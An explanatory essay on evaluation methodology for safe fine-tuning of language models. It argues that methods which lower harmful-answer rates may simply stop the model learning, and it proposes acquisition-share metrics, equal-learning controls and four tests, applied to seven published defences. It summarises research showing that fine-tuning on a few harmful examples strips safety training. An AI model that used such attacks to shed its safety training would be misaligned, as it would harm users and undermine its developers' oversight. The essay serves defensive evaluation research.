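# Mistaking failure to learn for preserved safety in fine-tuning research

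## Why a model that learns nothing looks safe

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to improve it at one job, such as answering legal questions or calling software tools. Most models that people fine-tune have already had safety training, and fine-tuning can undo part of it. Researchers have proposed many methods to prevent this, and the usual evidence for a method is that the model still gives few harmful answers afterwards. But a model that learned nothing from fine-tuning would also give few harmful answers, so a low rate of harm is weak evidence for a method unless researchers also show how much of the new task the model learned.

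### Safety training, fine-tuning and the attack success rate

Developers first train a chat model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. The resulting model can write, but it doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests, such as a request to explain how to rob a bank. Developers then teach it to refuse through safety training. They show it harmful requests paired with refusals, or they have people compare answers and reward the model for the kind people prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) describes the intended result as a model that complies with ordinary prompts and refuses harmful ones.

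Many providers sell fine-tuning of safety-trained models as a service. A customer uploads examples, and the provider runs the training and hosts the new model. The starting model is the safety-trained model before fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning trains it on the task data with no added safety measure, and is the baseline for every protective method.

Much fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes them and trains small added matrices. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the technique, reports that it reduces the number of trainable parameters for GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000. LoRA also keeps all the changes from fine-tuning in one place, where researchers can measure, shrink or edit them.

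Researchers test whether safety survived fine-tuning by giving the model a few hundred harmful requests and having a second model, the judge, label the answers. The attack success rate (ASR), also called the harmfulness rate or harmful compliance, is the share of these requests that the model answers harmfully. Judges differ in strictness, so ASRs from different papers are rarely directly comparable.

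An ASR helps measure retention, which is how much of the starting model's safe behaviour is left after fine-tuning, but not acquisition, which is how much the model improved on the new task over the starting model's score.

### The finding of 2023 and what became of it

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) raised this field's central worry, that fine-tuning on ordinary data can make a model less safe. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one epoch (one pass through the data) on ordinary public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images with helpful answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst score rose in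 every case.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Deliberately fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Harmless datasets did far less damage, but it was surprising that they did any. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness may pull against harmlessness. They also found that damage was generally greater with larger learning rates, which move the weights further at each training step, and with smaller batches, which use fewer examples per step.

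They tried one remedy, mixing refusals into the Alpaca data. Adding 500 refusals lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the starting 5.5%. They wrote that a thorough study of how much such remedies reduce usefulness was beyond the scope of their work. Much later work has not studied this thoroughly either. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, call performance on the new task "often neglected in the fine-tuning and safety literature".

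The 2023 result has held up better as a warning than as a general law. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), the widest test so far, Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight newer chat models. Refusal weakened in 84 of them, meaning that harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points. The effect depended heavily on the data. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 of its LoRA runs on the seven main models, while grade-school maths problems (the GSM8K dataset) and medical exam questions mostly changed it by no more than a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where GSM8K raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. In a typical example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused a bank-robbery request before fine-tuning, began a numbered plan after training on Alpaca, and still refused after training on GSM8K.

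Cao and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of each starting model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Applied unchanged at the last word of the request, the probes worked as well in all 138 fine-tuned models as they had before fine-tuning. "Forgetting", the usual word for this damage, is therefore slightly imprecise, because the models refuse less even though their internal states still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

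Chance can also make one fine-tuning method look safer than another. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated each fine-tuning run with five random seeds. Harm rose in every setting, but by varying amounts. One small Llama model, trained on Dolly for four epochs, ended with a harm rate between 73% and 82%, depending on the seed. A gap of a few points between two methods, each run once, is therefore weak evidence that one protects better.

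Researchers disagree about whether this loss of safety is avoidable. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) attributes it more often to poor optimization choices than to an inherent trade-off, and reports reducing an unsafe-response rate of 16% by choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps more carefully. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how much safety and capability a fine-tuned model can have at once. Both can be right, since a limit may exist and ordinary training runs may still fall well short of it.

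### The families of protective methods

Here it is more useful to sort defences by what they do to the model than by when they act, which is how surveys tend to sort them. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024), for example, divides them into four stages: pre-training, safety training, fine-tuning, and repair afterwards.

- Penalties on change add a training cost that grows as the model departs from the starting model, whether in its weights, its internal activations or its output probabilities (the last is a KL penalty).
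- Projection of updates removes the part of a weight change that conflicts with safety, either at every training step or once at the end, as a method called Safe LoRA does.
- Replay mixes stored safety examples into the task data during fine-tuning.
- Merging combines the fine-tuned weights with those of a safer model once training is over.
- Changes to prompts or data leave the training rule as it is, and instead filter out harmful examples, say, or add safety instructions to the prompt.

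Several of these defences are designed to limit how much fine-tuning can change the model. *Surgery* (2026), which proposes a new defence, describes methods at the fine-tuning stage as "constraining deviations from the aligned model" and filtering out harmful data. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, includes among its examples layer freezing, which stops part of the network from learning.

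### How the error arises

If a method has a bug that lets the training code run to the end without changing the weights, the "fine-tuned" model is identical to the starting model, so its ASR is unchanged and its retention is perfect. In a table that listed only ASR, this method would match or beat nearly every method that does train the model.

A learning rate of zero has the same effect as a bug that prevents learning. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) describes it as the limiting case of "no learning and no forgetting". Just above zero, the model barely changes, so it gains little on the task and keeps almost everything it had before. No threshold separates a failed training run of this kind from a safety method.

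Real methods have settings that do the same job as the learning rate. Elastic weight consolidation, one of the methods that Alssum and colleagues adapt from research on learning tasks in sequence, minimises

task loss + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢˢᵃᶠᵉ)²

Here θᵢ is a weight in the model, θᵢˢᵃᶠᵉ is the same weight in the starting model, and Fᵢ estimates how much that weight matters to safe behaviour. The researcher chooses λ, and setting it to zero gives plain fine-tuning. As λ grows, every weight with a positive Fᵢ stays closer to its starting value, and at very large λ those weights hardly move. If the Fᵢ are good estimates, the penalty protects the weights that matter to safety and leaves the rest free to change. If they are poor, the penalty restricts learning in general. The ASR falls in both cases, so it can't show on its own which one occurred. A researcher who chooses λ by its effect on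 ASR will also tend to choose a large value.

Other families of methods also limit how much the model learns. Average gradient episodic memory, a form of projection, compares the training step computed from the task data with the step computed from stored safety examples. Where the two conflict, it subtracts the conflicting part from the task step, which leaves a shorter step. Merging with the starting model moves the weights part of the way back to their original values. Replay is less prone to the problem because its safety examples train the model to refuse. But if the number of training steps is fixed, each step used for refusals leaves one fewer for the task.

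*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) partly explains why limiting weight changes might protect safety. It tracked the weights during harmless fine-tuning and found that as safety declined, they drifted further toward what it calls danger directions. If the damage accumulates as the weights move, then almost any method that makes them move less will reduce it, whatever the theory behind the method.

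Fraser and colleagues showed the effect without any protective method. They kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, replaced the answers with ones a Llama model had written, and fine-tuned that same model on them. With the same training procedure, harmfulness was far lower than after training on the human-written answers, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions it was even below the starting level. They attribute the difference to how new the content was. A model has little to learn from answers it would have given anyway. If someone had presented the swap as a safety technique and published only the attack success rate, it would have looked excellent.

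Suppose plain fine-tuning raises task accuracy from 40% to 60% and attack success rate (ASR) from 2% to 20%, while a new method ends at 44% accuracy and 5% ASR. A paper could truthfully report that the new method cuts harmful answers by three quarters compared with plain fine-tuning. But the model made only a fifth of the normal accuracy gain, and plain fine-tuning might also have had an ASR of 5% if stopped early at 44% accuracy. A fair comparison uses models with the same accuracy on the new task.

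An accuracy column helps only if the reader also knows the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. If the model started at 58%, a method that ended at 59% would look about as good as plain fine-tuning at 60%, even though the model had learned half as much. Joshi and colleagues chose tasks on which their models had plenty of room to improve, so that a method couldn't seem to preserve old abilities simply because the model had learned little.

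### An old dilemma with two sides

Neural network researchers call the underlying problem the "stability-plasticity dilemma", a term that Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, traces to his own work of 1980. Stability is a network's ability to keep old behaviour, and plasticity is its ability to take on new behaviour. His example is a person who learns a new friend's face without forgetting their family's faces. In an earlier paper on brain signals, *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory*, Grossberg (1984) asked how a system achieves "stability without rigidity and adaptability without chaos". He gave the example of adults whose ability to reach for things has been steady for years but adapts quickly when they put on prisms that turn their view upside down.

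Safety benchmarks miss rigidity, a model's failure to learn new things. Most methods for safe fine-tuning exist to prevent the better-known failure, catastrophic forgetting, in which a network abruptly loses old knowledge while learning something new. *The Embodied Brain of SOVEREIGN2* notes that the stability-plasticity dilemma predates the idea of catastrophic forgetting and concerns the balance between fast learning and stable memory. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, observed that researchers had mostly treated too much plasticity and too much stability as separate problems, in separate literatures. Fine-tuning papers continue this separation when they score a method on forgetting alone.

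### Cases that are not the error

A small weight change is not a problem if the model learned the task. Joshi and colleagues trained one model to use software tools under two plain fine-tuning settings. The gentler setting, with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, scored only 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task and 9.27 points higher on a suite of older general abilities, such as writing code and following instructions. Because the model learned the new task nearly as well under the gentler setting, the higher score on older abilities is a real gain in retention. The same reasoning applies when the old behaviour is refusal. The size of the weight change also cannot replace measuring what the model learned or lost. The same researchers tracked how far the weights moved and saw no noticeable difference between the settings that caused catastrophic forgetting and those that did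 not.

A method whose only evidence is a low attack success rate (ASR) is unproven, but it may still be useful. It may protect safety selectively while also slowing learning somewhat, and measuring how much the model learned can show this.

When an attacker fine-tunes a model on harmful examples, a good defence keeps the model from learning them, so a failure to learn is the goal. *Antibody* (2026) describes one such defence, TAR, which prepares a model in advance so that its error on harmful examples stays high even after training on them. The harder case is a customer's dataset that is mostly harmless with some harmful examples mixed in. There the defence should block the harmful part and let the model learn the rest, so the researcher has to measure how well the model learns the harmless part. A method that blocks both will have a low attack success rate (ASR), but the customer will get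 a model that has learned nothing from their data.

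## How to measure learning and retention together

*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) writes safe fine-tuning as an optimisation problem with a constraint. If W₀ is the starting model, ΔW the change to its weights and L the model's error on a dataset, the aim is to

minimise L(W₀ + ΔW; task data)

subject to L(W₀ + ΔW; safety data) ≤ L(W₀; safety data) + ε

where ε is the rise in safety error that the developer will tolerate. A ΔW of zero always satisfies the constraint, so researchers need a separate number for learning.

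### Forgetting, backward transfer and intransigence

Such numbers already exist in continual learning, the study of networks that learn several tasks one after another. Let acc(k, j) be a network's accuracy on task j after it has trained on tasks 1 to k. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined backward transfer as the average change in accuracy on each earlier task, from the moment the network finished training on it to the end of all T tasks:

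BWT = 1/(T − 1) · Σ [acc(T, i) − acc(i, i)], summed over i = 1 to T − 1

A negative value means that the network forgot. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measured forgetting from the best accuracy the network had ever reached on the old task:

forgetting of task j after task k = [highest acc(l, j) for any l < k] − acc(k, j)

In their example, accuracy on the first of four tasks goes from 70% to 80%, then 60%, then 50%. Forgetting is 30 points because it is measured from the 80% peak, while backward transfer for that task is −20 points because it is measured from the initial 70%. Safe fine-tuning has only two stages, safety training and the new task, so the two measures give the same number with opposite signs. A model that learns nothing from the new task scores zero on both, which counts as perfect retention.

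Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's results include a case of this kind. They trained networks on 20 tasks, each a set of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. One baseline used a separate small network for each task, with a twentieth of the usual hidden units. Training one network could not disturb another, so backward transfer was zero, but average accuracy after one pass through the data was 56%. Their proposed method reached 86%, with backward transfer of +0.05. They advised using backward transfer to choose between models with similar average accuracy, which is close to an equal-learning comparison.

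Chaudhry and colleagues gave the failure to learn a name, intransigence, and a formula:

intransigence on task k = acc*(k) − acc(k, k)

Here acc*(k) is the accuracy on task k of a reference model trained on the data of all k tasks at once. The definition allows other references when training that model would take too much compute. For fine-tuning, the natural choice is the plain fine-tuned model.

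In one of their experiments, a network learned the ten handwritten digits in five pairs, and at test time it had to choose among all the digits seen so far. With no protection against forgetting, forgetting was 0.62 and intransigence was 0.29. A version of elastic weight consolidation, the weight penalty described earlier, cut forgetting to 0.08 but raised intransigence to 0.77, so the network was right on at most 23% of the last pair of digits. Its average accuracy over all the digits still rose from 38.0% to 55.8%, so an average over old and new tasks would also have hidden how poorly it learned the last pair.

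Less forgetting did not always make a better network. When the researchers let a network trained with a related penalty, called Path Integral, keep ten examples of each earlier digit, forgetting rose from 0.11 to 0.24, but intransigence fell from 0.80 to 0.05 and average accuracy rose from 57.6% to 78.7%. None of this was visible on an easier test, in which the researchers told the network which pair a digit came from. Networks trained with either penalty then showed almost no forgetting and almost no intransigence.

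### Trainability

Defences against deliberate attacks need a measure of learning as well. Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out four conditions for a model that can withstand an attacker who fine-tunes it on harmful data:

- Resistance: harmful training fails, or takes more steps than the attacker can afford.
- Stability: the defended model does about as well on harmless tasks as the undefended one.
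- Generalization: the defence also works against harmful data that the defender never saw.
- Trainability: people can still fine-tune the model on harmless data.

Trainability requires that

best score of the defended model after t₁ steps ≈ best score of the undefended model after t₂ steps, with |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε

where both models train on the same harmless dataset. Rosati and colleagues call this condition optional, since a defence without it still stops the attacker. They add that people would then be under pressure to undo the defence simply to get ordinary work done. For a customer who pays for fine-tuning, trainability is the point of the exercise.

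Their own small demonstration met the stability condition and resisted a short attack, but the defended model was not trainable. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat to refuse harmful questions while keeping its error high on harmful answers, then attacked it by fine-tuning on such answers. After 75 steps, GPT-4 rated the model's answers 1.22 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, the same as the original model before any attack. But the defended model also could not learn the harmless task of turning sentences about video games into structured records. The harmfulness rating also failed to distinguish refusals from incoherent text. Before the attack, the model declined to explain how to clog someone's toilet, but by step 75 it answered with strings like "a the the whole of your own".

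### The acquisition share

To compare methods across tasks, it helps to express learning as a fraction of what plain fine-tuning achieves. If T is the score on the new task, the acquisition share is

a = (T_method − T_start) / (T_plain − T_start)

An acquisition share of 0 means the model learned nothing, and 1 means it learned as much as under plain fine-tuning. It can exceed 1, and it is negative if the model got worse at the task. With plain fine-tuning as the reference, intransigence is T_plain − T_method, so a equals 1 minus intransigence divided by the plain gain. The matching share for harmfulness, with H as the ASR, is

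h = (H_method − H_start) / (H_plain − H_start)

so h is the fraction of the usual damage that the method lets through.

Other research already uses ratios of this form. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the "performance gap recovered", which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023 for experiments where a large model learns from a smaller model's labels. This measure is the large model's gain over the small one, divided by the gain it would have made with correct labels.

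*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a table with all three scores needed to calculate the acquisition share. The researchers taught Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors, which it could not have known before, and tracked its performance on four benchmarks of general ability. These benchmarks measure common sense, knowledge and instruction following, not refusal, but the calculation is the same. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 53.5% on the new facts.

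| Method | Task score | Acquisition share | Average change in general abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 83.5% | 1.00 | −9.6 points |
| Plain, small learning rate | 65.8% | 0.41 | −1.5 points |
| STM | 53.8% | 0.01 | +0.6 points |
| L2 penalty on weight change | 83.5% | 1.00 | −5.4 points |
| FINCH | 83.3% | 0.99 | +0.1 points |

STM leaves out of training the words that the model finds hardest to predict. It ranks first for general abilities, but it learned 1% as much as plain fine-tuning. FINCH, the method that Prashant and colleagues propose, takes smaller steps on batches where the error is high. It preserved nearly as much as STM and learned almost as much as plain fine-tuning. A method can also fail to learn the task and still damage the model. On Llama-3-8B, STM's task score ended two points below where it started, a share of −0.07 of plain fine-tuning's gain, and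 general abilities fell by 3.4 points.

### When the denominator is small

Both shares become unreliable when plain fine-tuning changes little, because the denominator is then small. The results of Vishnubhotla and colleagues include several such cases. One is on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions with 389 test items. Qwen-3-8B scored 86.38% before plain fine-tuning and 91.00% after, a gain of 4.62 points, or 18 questions. The safest version of Safe LoRA, which edits the weight change after training, scored 91.52%. Its acquisition share of 1.11 suggests 11% more learning than plain fine-tuning, but the difference is only two questions, or 0.52 points. The standard error of a single score at this accuracy and test size is about 1.5 points.

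The harmfulness share can go wrong more badly, since the damage it divides by may be close to zero or even negative. In the same experiments the starting Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 5.11% of the safety questions:

| Training data | Plain fine-tuning | Safe LoRA version | Harmfulness share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 6.93% | 2.50% | −1.43 |
| Science10k (science) | 3.62% | 6.72% | −1.08 |

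The maths model ended up safer than both the starting model and the plainly fine-tuned one, while the science model ended up more harmful than both. Their harmfulness shares are still similar, because plain fine-tuning on the science data made the model slightly safer, which made the denominator negative. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes the same defect in the performance gap recovered metric, which it treats as invalid when the weak model outscores the ceiling.

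Researchers should therefore report the raw scores and the number of test items alongside any share. An experiment cannot test learning if plain fine-tuning hardly improves the task score. If plain fine-tuning does little harm, as in most of the runs on grade-school maths by Cao and colleagues, a method has little damage to prevent, so a low ASR is not evidence that it works.

### General benchmarks do not measure acquisition

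Many papers have a column headed "utility", which may refer to either of two different quantities. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports them separately. Its "utility preservation" scores are accuracy on benchmarks such as MMLU, which tests general knowledge and reasoning. Its "trainability" scores are accuracy on sentiment, news classification and maths after fine-tuning on harmless data for each.

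MMLU accuracy after fine-tuning on legal documents measures retention, as the ASR does, because a model that learned nothing from the documents would keep its original score. A table with a low ASR and an unchanged MMLU score therefore shows that the model retained its safety and general knowledge, but not whether it learned anything from the fine-tuning.

Good scores now do not guarantee that a model can learn later, either. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) measure plasticity by fine-tuning a model on a task and testing it on that task. They varied weight decay, a setting that pulls weights toward zero, during the first stage of training. In some cases, a higher setting made the model worse at predicting text but better at downstream tasks after fine-tuning, so a benchmark taken before fine-tuning would have favoured the less adaptable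 model.

Training a model on one task can also improve related skills. In a 2025 Alignment Forum post, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. It also got better at finding remainders, which never appeared explicitly in the training data. They scored task performance, wider capability gains and alignment separately, though they merged the first two scores in their plots. The acquisition share covers only the trained task, measured on questions held out from training. Wider gains are worth reporting, but they cannot replace that measurement.

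### Controls built from plain fine-tuning

An acquisition share shows how much a model learned, but not how safe plain fine-tuning would have been after the same amount of learning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) call it "trivial" that models which change less also forget less, and instead ask whether one training method forgets less than another at a similar level of learning. Answering that requires plain fine-tuned models at several levels of learning, and there are ways to get them that take little compute.

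With early stopping, the researcher saves copies of the model during plain fine-tuning, finds the copy whose task score matches the protected model's, and compares the attack success rates of the two. This takes no extra training. But training schedules usually lower the learning rate toward the end, and a copy saved halfway has not been through that phase. Biderman and colleagues avoided the problem by training a separate model for each training length, from 1 to 16 epochs in their instruction-tuning experiments.

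**A tuned learning rate.** Prashant and colleagues prove that, for a network with bounded weights and smooth activation functions, each training step obeys

rise in error on old tasks ≤ C₁ · η · √loss + C₂ · η² · loss

where η is the learning rate, loss is the current error on the training batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. A smaller η lowers this ceiling on forgetting with no protective method at all. It can also slow learning, as in their small-learning-rate run, which achieved 41% of the plain gain. That run is a useful control because it rules out the simplest explanation of FINCH's result, that FINCH merely trains more gently. A new method should have to beat plain fine-tuning at its best learning rate, not at one copied from another paper.

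**The scaled-back control.** Here the researcher trains normally, then shrinks the whole weight change by a factor α between 0 and 1:

θ(α) = θ_start + α · (θ_plain − θ_start) = (1 − α) · θ_start + α · θ_plain

With LoRA, this means multiplying the added weight change by α. The researcher tries several values and keeps the one whose task score matches the protected model's. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) proposed the formula as a method in its own right, called WiSE-FT, for image classifiers. The paper found that α = 0.5 was close to the best choice in a range of experiments. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied the same formula to language models to combine the varied answers of early training with the accuracy of later training.

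Scaling back is not guaranteed to work. Networks are not linear in their weights, and averaging two of them typically gives a useless network unless they share part of their training history, as they do here. Even with that shared history, WiSE-FT reached 82.5% on the task in Prashant and colleagues' Qwen3-4B experiment but lost 15.7 points of general ability, compared with 9.6 for plain fine-tuning. A protective method would have beaten that control too easily, so it is safer to run more than one control and compare the method with the best of them.

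The scaled-back control shrinks every part of the weight change equally. Methods that remove only a chosen part also need to be compared with random removals of the same size. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) provides a measure of how much of an update a projection keeps, which helps match the sizes.

A single pair of learning and forgetting scores depends on the settings that produced it, so it is more informative to compare methods across a range of settings. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), for example, varies the strength of a penalty, with zero strength equivalent to ordinary LoRA. Raising the strength reduced forgetting, but it also reduced or slowed learning. Running many strengths produced a curve of forgetting against learning that the researchers could compare with other methods' results. If two methods lie on the same curve, the one that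 looks safer has also learned less and doesn't offer a better trade-off.

Wortsman and colleagues use a measure from earlier image research that turns this comparison into a number. They want to know how well a model copes with unfamiliar images, such as sketches, given how well it does on familiar ones:

effective robustness = accuracy on unfamiliar images − β(accuracy on familiar images)

The function β gives the accuracy on unfamiliar images that one would expect from ordinary models with the same accuracy on familiar ones. The equivalent for safe fine-tuning is

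safety gap at equal learning = H_plain(T_method) − H_method

where H_plain(T) is the ASR of plain fine-tuning when its task score is T. A positive gap means that the method is safer than plain fine-tuning that learned equally much. Actual learning-forgetting curves for language models supply the values of H_plain.

### An invented example

Suppose a starting model scores 20% on a new task and has an attack success rate (ASR) of 2%. Plain fine-tuning raises the task score to 60% and the ASR to 30%. Two research groups propose protective methods, A and B, and someone builds a control for each.

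| Model | Task score | ASR | Acquisition share | Harmfulness share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 60% | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| Method A | 28% | 4% | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Plain, stopped early | 28% | 3% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Method B | 57% | 9% | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Plain, scaled back | 57% | 18% | 0.93 | 0.57 |

A fails because it is no safer than plain fine-tuning at equal learning, even though its ASR is lower than B's. A cuts harmful answers by 87% compared with full plain fine-tuning, and B cuts them by 70%. But A made only a fifth of the normal gain, and plain fine-tuning stopped at the same task score has an ASR one point lower, so A's safety gap is −1 point. B made nearly all of the normal gain, and its ASR is 9 points below its control's, so it passes if repeated runs differ by only two or three points.

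The two shares would not have settled this without the controls, because harm in this example does not grow in proportion to learning. Plain fine-tuning does little harm over the first eight points of task score and most of its harm later, so almost any method that stops early will show a smaller share of the damage than of the learning. Without the controls, Method A's 7% of the damage and 20% of the learning could be explained by stopping early.

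### Four tests and three verdicts

A published claim that a method keeps a model safe while it learns a task should meet four tests.

1. The task leaves room to learn, and the paper prints the starting score. Rosati and colleagues recommend tasks that models do badly on before training and much better on afterwards.
2. Acquisition is close to that of plain fine-tuning. No formula fixes the line, but nine tenths of the plain gain is a reasonable guide where the denominator is large enough to trust.
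3. The researchers tuned the plain baseline, including its learning rate and length of training, with as much care as their own method. An undertrained baseline makes the method's acquisition share look too high, and an overtrained one can exaggerate the harm that the method prevents.
4. The safety gap at equal learning is larger than the variation between repeated runs.

Safety scores vary between runs for more than one reason. Fraser and colleagues ran the same safety benchmark five times on the same models, with some randomness in how the models chose their words. Scores varied without any retraining, generally more for fine-tuned models than for starting models. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing each request once misclassifies 7.6% of requests as safe or unsafe. Averaging over hundreds of requests will cancel out some of these errors, but differences between training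 runs add further variation. In Fraser and colleagues' noisiest setting, the spread between random seeds was nine points, which equals B's entire advantage. Azarbal and colleagues found little variation between runs in one of their two experiments and wide confidence intervals in the other, so a margin of error taken from another paper is not much use.

A claim **passes** if the published numbers satisfy all four tests. It **fails** if they show that the model learned much less than under plain fine-tuning, or that the safety gap disappears at equal learning. The verdict is **cannot be told** if the paper omits the starting score, uses a task with no room to learn, leaves the baseline untuned, or gives no way to compare models at equal learning or to judge the noise.

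Suppose a method achieves half the normal gain on the task, but the model is clearly safer than one trained with plain fine-tuning and stopped at the same gain. The method fails the acquisition test but does protect the model. Some developers would accept less learning in exchange for that safety if the tradeoff were clear in the paper.

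## What the papers that propose methods report

This section applies the four tests to results from eight papers, published between 2024 and 2026, that propose protective methods. The papers are a selected sample, so they can illustrate how a failure to learn is mistaken for preserved safety, but not how often this happens in the field. Seven of the methods have published enough scores to check. None of the seven passes all four tests, although two come close.

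### How the methods work

Safe LoRA and AsFT both use the difference in weights between a model's public chat version, which has had safety training, and its public base version, which has not. This difference, V, consists of one matrix for each layer.

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, edit the LoRA weight change ΔW once, after fine-tuning. They replace it with

C · ΔW, where C = V Vᵀ / ‖V‖

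and ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. They do this only in layers where C · ΔW points in a very different direction from ΔW, on the theory that those layers have moved away from safety. C is a quick substitute for a true projection, which would keep some directions at full size and remove the rest. C also rescales what it keeps, so Safe LoRA may protect a model partly by shrinking the weight change.

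Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, use V while the model trains. They minimise

task loss + λ · ‖ΔW − P · ΔW‖²

where P is the true projection onto the directions of V. The penalty grows with the part of the weight change that lies outside those directions. They chose it because their models lost safety much faster when the weights moved that way.

*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) builds the protection into the LoRA matrices. It adds a fixed safety module calculated from safety data and starts the trainable matrices at values suited to the task.

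Two other methods correct individual training steps. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, calculate one gradient from the task data, g_task, and another from safety data, g_safe. If the two conflict, meaning that g_task · g_safe is negative, they replace the task gradient with

g_task − (g_task · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) · g_safe

Average gradient episodic memory uses the same subtraction. SafeGrad then adds the safety gradient, which comes from a KL penalty that keeps the model's responses to harmful requests close to the starting model's.

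Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, object that the average error on safety examples can stay low while a few examples get much worse. They set a limit on the number of bad cases instead, which they call a chance constraint:

share of safety examples whose error rises by more than τ ≤ α

In their main experiments, τ is 0.1 and α is 5%. A count changes in jumps, which makes it useless for calculating gradients, so they replace it with a continuous upper bound. They leave a training step unchanged if it stays within the limit, and otherwise make the smallest correction that brings it within the limit.

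Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, alternate between 100 steps on safety examples and 900 steps on the customer's data. Each phase minimises

loss on that phase's data + (ρ/2) · ‖w − w_prev‖²

where w is the current weights and w_prev is the weights at the end of the previous phase. The second term limits how far one phase can drift from the result of the other.

Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, use a form of replay called Paraphrase, in which the safety examples imitate the style of the customer's task. They report that it reduces harm and maintains task performance for Llama-2 7B on three multiple-choice datasets.

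The newest method, ASCENT, aims to make the model safer than it was at the start. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, use a second model as a safety judge and estimate which change to the weights would raise its score most. They keep the 32 strongest components of that change. Every 16 training steps, they move the weights a fixed distance in this direction. Between those moves, they measure how far the task update goes along each component, cᵢ, and shrink it only where it goes the unsafe way:

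cᵢ becomes cᵢ / (1 + λ wᵢ²) if cᵢ is negative

Here wᵢ is the relative strength of component i.

### Seven results side by side

For each method, the table shows the task on which plain fine-tuning ended furthest from a perfect score. Each pair of numbers is the task score followed by the percentage of harmful answers. The judges differ between rows, so the harm figures are comparable only within a row.

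| Method | Task and model | Start | Plain fine-tuning | With the method | Acquisition share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Dialogue summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat | 34.0 / 3.0 | 50.7 / 45.5 | 49.8 / 8.8 | 0.95 | Cannot be told |
| Lisa | Maths, Llama-2-7B | about 4.3 / 33.8 | 22.1 / 52.3 | 17.9 / 36.8 | 0.76 | Fails |
| SaLoRA (retest) | Dialogue summaries, Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 / 24.0 | 45.0 / 34.5 | 43.9 / 33.0 | 0.94 | Fails |
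| SafeGrad | Maths, Gemma-3-4B | not listed | 60.0 / 33.2 | 66.2 / 3.8 | unknown | Cannot be told |
| AsFT | Maths, Llama-2-7B-Chat | not listed | 23.8 / 56.0 | 26.0 / 14.4 | unknown | Cannot be told |
| Chance constraint | Maths, Qwen-3.5-4B | 17.0 / 35.0 | 63.3 / 63.7 | 26.7 / 36.0 | 0.21 | Fails |
| ASCENT | Dialogue summaries, Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 / 24.0 | 45.0 / 34.5 | 45.8 / 9.0 | 1.05 | Cannot be told |

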